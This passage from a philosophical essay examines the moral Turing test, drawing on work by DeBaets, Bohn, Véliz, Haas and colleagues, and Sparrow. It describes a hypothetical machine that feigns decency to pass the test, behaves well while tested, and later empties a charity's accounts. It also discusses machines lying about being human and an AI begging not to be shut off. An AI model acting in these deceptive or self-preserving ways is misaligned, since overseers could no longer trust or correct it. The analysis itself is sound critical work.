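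The experiment suggests that a judge could ask about the same act twice, with a proud narrator and then a frightened one, and see whether the verdict changes more than a person's would. This test might expose Qwen-3-8B, but probably not GPT-5.1. With only four people to compare against, it is hard to say how much change would look suspicious. Only one of the four followed the models' usual pattern, and another rated the acts 0.85 points *more* acceptable when the emotion was negative.

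Longer stories may call for a different test. Saim and Jiang mention a study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave models dilemmas from the same forum and found that the models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on. An imitator has to learn both which emotions people approve of and when an emotion matters to them.

The contestant's mood could matter too. If a judge is rude for twenty minutes, a human contestant may become irritable and assess other people more harshly. The machine would need to change its answers in the same way. It wouldn't have to be annoyed itself, since it might instead keep track of how annoyed a person would be by then.

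### The dilemma about consciousness

A critic might reply that tracking annoyance is not enough and that real moral reactions come from conscious experience. Someone who is ashamed consciously feels the shame, in addition to going quiet and changing the subject.

If conscious experience makes no difference to what people say or do, a machine without it could behave exactly as a person does, and no judge could detect its absence. Imitation would then not require consciousness, though consciousness might still matter a great deal morally.

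Suppose that consciousness does affect behaviour, so that people go quiet *because* shame feels the way it does. A machine might then need consciousness to pass, or only something else that produces the same behaviour. To imitate shame, an engineer could store a number that rises whenever the judge catches the machine in a lie and makes its next few replies shorter. Few people would call that number shame, but the judge would see only the shorter replies.

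To prove that no machine could pass, the critic has to show that consciousness changes people's answers enough for a judge to notice, that no substitute could produce the same answers, and that no machine could be conscious. A substitute is logically possible, at least for a test of limited length, because Block's lookup table would give the right answers and hardly anyone thinks a table is conscious. The table is too big to build, so the critic could still argue that every substitute small enough to build would fail. But nobody has shown this, and the critic would also have to explain why a machine couldn't be conscious when a brain can.

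People's talk about consciousness doesn't settle whether a machine must be conscious to imitate them. A person may describe shame well because they have felt it, but a language model can learn to describe it from what such people have written. If consciousness shapes what people write, some of its effects are already in the model's training data.

### Building a moral agent

Being a moral agent may require more than imitation does. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) argues that a moral agent needs a body, the ability to learn, empathy and an aim toward the good. DeBaets thinks a machine with all four could probably be built.

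The requirement for a body is fairly modest, and the errand robot would easily meet it. The agent must affect the physical world, but it need not look human, and it can make a decision in one place and carry it out in another.

Empathy is harder. The agent has to recognise that others have their own thoughts and needs, give those needs some weight and respond to them. It might use sensors to detect signs of stress or a change in someone's tone of voice, and it must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack when it rushes in to help. DeBaets describes an early responsive robot, Kismet, built at MIT, which cowered and whimpered when someone yelled at it. DeBaets thinks that existing robots meet all four requirements in simple forms, and that engineers need to improve and combine these rather than invent something wholly new.

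DeBaets does not require a moral agent to have humanlike consciousness, because decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them. Dropping that requirement makes it much easier to believe that someone could build a moral agent, but it is also the most doubtful part of the argument. A robot could detect distress and bring help without caring about anyone, and many people would say it had no empathy. DeBaets replies that we don't need to observe consciousness in a machine to treat it as an empathetic moral agent. That is a reasonable rule for how to treat a robot, but it doesn't show that the robot has empathy in the ordinary sense.

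Even if DeBaets is right, building such an agent is different from passing a moral Turing test. An imitator doesn't need to aim at the good, as the swindler shows. DeBaets expects artificial moral agents to be largely free of greed and the lust for power, but to have faults of their own, such as taking things too literally or getting stuck when priorities conflict. A judge could use any of these differences from humans to pick out the machine.

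## What a pass would show about the machine

If something could pass a moral Turing test without being a moral agent, a machine's pass wouldn't prove that the machine is a moral agent. Doubts about whether machines can be moral agents would also be no reason to expect them to fail. Some people deny that a machine could pass because they think machines can't be moral agents, but they are assuming that only a moral agent could pass.

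### From passing to acting morally

Bohn defends the moral Turing test as a good "sufficiency test" for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. On this view, a machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails may also act morally, like the errand robot that judges identify because it returns the money. Bohn's claim is therefore compatible with a machine failing because it is good, but a machine that passed without acting morally would refute it.

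An argument from behaviour to Bohn's conclusion needs something like these steps.

1. A machine that passes behaves as people do in moral matters.
2. People who behave in those ways act morally.
3. Whether someone acts morally depends only on how they behave.
4. A machine that passes therefore acts morally.

A rigorous test that included records of conduct would be good evidence for the first premise. The second is ambiguous. If acting morally means doing the right thing, the premise is false, because people often do wrong and a robot that keeps the thirty pounds can pass by behaving like them. If it means acting in a way that deserves praise or blame, as a falling branch does not, the premise is plausible. But the argument then depends heavily on the claim that only behaviour counts, and philosophers disagree about that.

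The philosopher Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), and Bohn responded in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Proudfoot had already offered an unusual interpretation of Turing's own test. Wheeler's *Deceptive Appearances* (2020) quotes her as saying that, for Turing, a machine is intelligent if it "appears intelligent to an average interrogator" in an unrestricted game. Philosophers call this a response-dependence view, because whether the machine is intelligent depends on how people respond to it. Colour may work like this, if being red is just looking red to ordinary people in daylight.

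The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes this view and two others. On the behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive view, success in the game is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain.

Response-dependence suits morality less well than it might suit intelligence. A swindler appears kind to the average victim, and a slave-owner may have appeared decent to his average neighbour, but neither appearance settles whether the person is good. The inductive view is more promising because it treats a pass as evidence, which further facts could outweigh. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the machine's success.

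### Moral zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that give to charity, betray their friends and apologise exactly as people do, but feel no sympathy or remorse. By definition, they would pass every version of the moral Turing test that relies on imitation, including one that examined their conduct for years.

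Véliz argues that they would still not be moral agents.

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. Acting for a moral reason requires understanding why it matters and caring about it.
3. Understanding and caring about harm require having felt pleasure and pain.
4. Moral zombies and present algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

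One of Véliz's examples is a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's struggle triggers an instruction in the robot, but Véliz denies that it gives the robot a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and doesn't know how aching arms feel. An agent doesn't need to have felt exactly the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

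The argument depends mainly on its second and third premises, and Véliz's evidence for them is partly out of date. She writes that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. Language models do change their answers when a user argues with them, though they sometimes give in to bad arguments too. Véliz could reply that this isn't persuasion, because persuasion requires feeling the pull of a reason. But she would then be assuming that feeling is necessary, so she couldn't use the claim that nobody can persuade a machine as evidence for that.

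A behaviourist would object that we judge other people by their conduct too. We thank a neighbour for returning a wallet without first examining her feelings. Turing made a similar point about thinking in 1950, observing that people usually follow the polite convention that everyone thinks.

Véliz gives two answers to the behaviourist claim that acting like a moral agent is enough to be one. One repeats the codifiability argument, using the example of a program that avoids making people cry and so refuses to vaccinate children. That argument is about whether a machine could pass the test, but the behaviourist is talking about a machine that already has.

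Véliz cares more about her other answer, which concerns blame. Some American for-profit colleges sell expensive, nearly worthless degrees and use algorithms to find poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. If the public blamed the algorithm, the people who designed and commissioned it would escape blame. Locking up a robot also wouldn't punish it if it didn't value freedom. These are good reasons to keep blaming the people, but they don't show that a machine could never share the blame, since an employer can be responsible for what an employee does even when the employee is also to blame.

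A better reply to the behaviourist is that we have evidence about other people besides their conduct. When you go quiet after being caught in a lie, you feel ashamed, and your neighbour, who has the same kind of brain and grew up in much the same way, probably does too. When a language model writes that it is ashamed, its training text could explain the words, which makes them weaker evidence of shame, though it doesn't prove the model feels nothing. The same words from an emulated brain would be much better evidence, because the emulation would reproduce the process that produces shame in people, whereas a lookup table's output would be no evidence at all.

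The same transcript can support different conclusions about different machines, so judges can't determine from the transcript alone what a pass shows about a machine. *When is any agent a moral agent?* rejects the moral Turing test as a decisive test of moral agency, which it defines by whether others can appropriately hold the agent responsible for its actions and their consequences.

### Competence and its imitation

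Even someone who doesn't care whether a machine feels anything may want to know why it gives good answers. Julia Haas, whose gridworld proposal came up earlier, has since worked on this problem with a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

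The distinction matters most in cases nobody has tested. Suppose two models both answer that a doctor should not give the last donated kidney to her cousin. One bases its answer on the other patients' claims, and the other on the fact that "cousin" usually appears near "conflict of interest" in its training data. If the cousin is the only compatible patient, the first model should change its answer and the second may not. The University of Alabama at Birmingham quotes the *Nature* paper's claim that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Decisions about organ transplants are among its examples.

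*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties that Haas and colleagues identify. The facsimile problem is that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training data when it appears to be reasoning. Moral decisions also depend on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral, so one correct answer shows little about which ones the model used. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks without holding a stable one.

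Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test can use a case where copying a familiar answer would give the wrong result, as it did when Schröder and colleagues changed "shame" to "shave". A confirmatory test might add a fact that should matter, then one that should not, and check that only the first changes the answer.

In a rigorous moral Turing test, a live judge can alter a new case and ask again, so a pass would be good evidence against shallow copying. But it would show that the machine responds to what people respond to, including things that shouldn't matter, such as whether the victim is good-looking. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes dropping the human baseline and measuring competence by structural conditions.

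What a pass would show also depends on how competence is defined. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a moral zombie could do. The swindler from the beginning of the report could even meet Haas and colleagues' definition, because he works out what a kind person would say by attending to everything a kind person would consider. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a stronger kind of competence that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. A test of answers can provide evidence of the swindler's kind of competence much more easily than evidence of concern.

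### A machine that wants to be trusted

Suppose a charity plans to let a machine run its accounts if it passes a moral Turing test. The machine's only aim is to control as much money as possible. It knows a great deal about people and works out that it will get the accounts only if it sounds like a decent bookkeeper. It answers every question as a decent bookkeeper would, passes, and empties the accounts a year later.

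The machine in this story could be good at ethics. Véliz cites Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, understanding human morality better doesn't guarantee better aims and could make bad ones easier to hide.

Watching what the machine does can easily miss rare misconduct. Suppose the machine behaves well except when it could steal a large sum undetected, and such a chance arises in one decision out of 10,000. The probability that a hundred randomly chosen decisions include such a chance is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1 per cent. Detection is even less likely if the machine can recognise a test, because it will wait until the test is over. The comparative version has the same weakness, since the machine can give better answers than the human while it waits.

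A pass can't show that a machine is safe. Arnold and Scheutz argued in 2016 that imitation is a flawed basis for evaluating a machine, even when the test looks at actions, because it leaves room for deception and poor reasoning and allows a machine to do worse than it could. They recommended verification instead, which means designing the system so that its reasoning is transparent and reliably indicates what it will do.

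An inspector could read a simple errand robot's instruction to return excess change and check that it controls the robot's movements. This is much harder with a language model, whose decisions come from billions of weights. The model can write out its reasons, but the inspector still has to establish that those reasons produced the decision. The machines most likely to pass a moral Turing test at present are also among the hardest to verify. That is a reason to do more work on verification, and not to give a machine the accounts merely because it talks well.

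### "Are you human?"

A judge can ask both contestants whether they are human. The machine would lose by saying no, and saying yes would be a lie. A joke or a change of subject will not help for long, because most people would simply say yes.

This conflict could make a pass evidence of bad character. Suppose a hundred machines are equally good at imitation. Ninety mean well and admit they are machines when asked, so only nine pass, all in games where the question never comes up. The other ten have bad aims and lie freely, and six pass. The share of bad machines rises from 10 per cent of the whole group to 40 per cent of those that pass.

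The example assumes that saying yes is dishonest, which is debatable. A poker player who bluffs doesn't usually count as a liar, because everyone at the table has agreed to play. Few people would call the man in Turing's original game dishonest for misleading the interrogator. The judges in a moral Turing test also know that one contestant is a machine trying to pass as human. A machine could therefore pretend to be human in the test and still be honest whenever it spoke sincerely.

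But a judge can appear to leave the game. She might write, "Please stop the test. I've just told you something I have never told anyone, and I need to know if there's a person there." A human can truthfully reassure her, but a decent machine should admit what it is, even if her message is a trick to expose it. The testers could avoid the problem by giving judges a button that ends the game and summons a member of staff, and by telling everyone that no message in the chat counts as leaving the game.

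An emulated brain with a person's memories could escape the conflict if nobody had told it about the copying. It would sincerely believe it was human and would say so without lying, but only because the testers had deceived it.

Good reasoning can also count against a machine, as Aharoni and Fernandes suspected in GPT-4's case. A machine that noticed a consideration most people miss would have to leave it out to pass. This does no harm in a game, but it could if developers rewarded a model for passing and then used it to give advice, because the model might have learned to omit its best points.

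This second conflict depends on which humans the testers choose, as the advice-column surveys suggest. A machine with unusually good judgement could be indistinguishable from people who also have it, if the testers recruited enough of them. The conflict would remain only if the machine reasoned better than any available human, and then no test of resemblance to humans would suit it.

### Changing the rules

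The philosopher Pantsar asks why anyone should connect intelligence with the ability to deceive, and he proposes a test that he says isn't based on deception. An AI joins a human community and passes if its members can't identify it as a computer after enough interactions. In a moral test, however, the members would eventually ask where the newcomer grew up, and an honest machine would have to tell them it was a computer.

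| Change | Lying about being human | Hiding better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Use the comparative version | No longer needed | No longer needed |
| Let judges only read transcripts | Still needed if the interrogator asks | Still needed |
| Ban questions about identity | Needed only if other questions require it | Still needed |
| Ban questions about identity and personal history | No longer needed | Still needed |
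| Recruit humans who reason as well | Still needed | No longer needed |

The comparative version removes both conflicts, but it doesn't test imitation.

Having judges read transcripts helps only if the testers control the questioning. A trained interrogator can avoid asking who the contestants are, and the readers cannot ask. Rathi and colleagues' results suggest that readers need not be much worse judges than people who question the contestants themselves.

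The test would have to ban questions about personal history as well as the question "Are you human?" A judge who asks, "When did you last break a promise?" gives an honest machine almost the same problem, because it has no childhood or marriage to draw on. Under the wider ban, the judge could ask what someone should do about the piano, not what the contestant once did about one. The judge would lose some useful evidence, such as how people talk about things they regret, but the machine could answer every question sincerely.

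With that wider ban, and human contestants who reason as well as the machine, the machine could answer honestly and still be indistinguishable from them. Passing would then be evidence only of how it judges cases and defends its judgements. For most purposes this is more useful to know than whether it can make up a personal history, which few people want from a moral adviser.

### A test of moral standing

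In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Sparrow proposed a way to tell when a machine has moral standing, meaning that others must respect its interests for its own sake. Unlike a moral Turing test, this test doesn't assess the machine's moral judgement.

In Sparrow's thought experiment, a hospital loses most of its power, and the senior medical officer can keep only one of two patients alive. Later, the battery of the hospital's diagnostic AI begins to fail. The officer must either switch the AI off, which will destroy it, or let the remaining patient die. The AI begs for power. Sparrow argues that machines will have the moral status of persons when the second choice is the same kind of dilemma as the first.

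If being a person depends on capacities such as self-awareness and reasoning, future machines might pass and could even have a stronger claim than the patient. Sparrow thinks this counts against that account of persons. He prefers one that ties personhood to responses such as grief, remorse and sympathy, and argues that machines can't properly evoke these without expressive bodies and faces like ours. *Can machines be people?* (2012) describes the test as a thought experiment. The choice has to be a dilemma for a *reasonable* person, so it isn't enough that some eccentric officer would save the machine.

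The triage test and the moral Turing test can give opposite results. A newborn baby can't answer questions about promises, but a reasonable person would agonise over letting it die. A lookup table that imitated Aunt Bertha would answer perfectly, but few people would hesitate to switch it off to save a patient. The diagnostic AI's begging is weak evidence that it has anything to lose, because a good imitator of human reactions would beg either way.

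Sparrow nevertheless connects moral standing to moral agency. He argues that a machine can be responsible for its actions only if others can punish it, that they can punish it only if an unjust punishment would wrong it, and that a machine can be wronged only if it has moral standing. On this view, no machine could be a moral agent until it passed the triage test, however well it did in conversation. The link between responsibility and punishment is the weakest part of the argument. People also hold each other responsible by demanding explanations, apologies and repairs, and these may not all require the power to punish.
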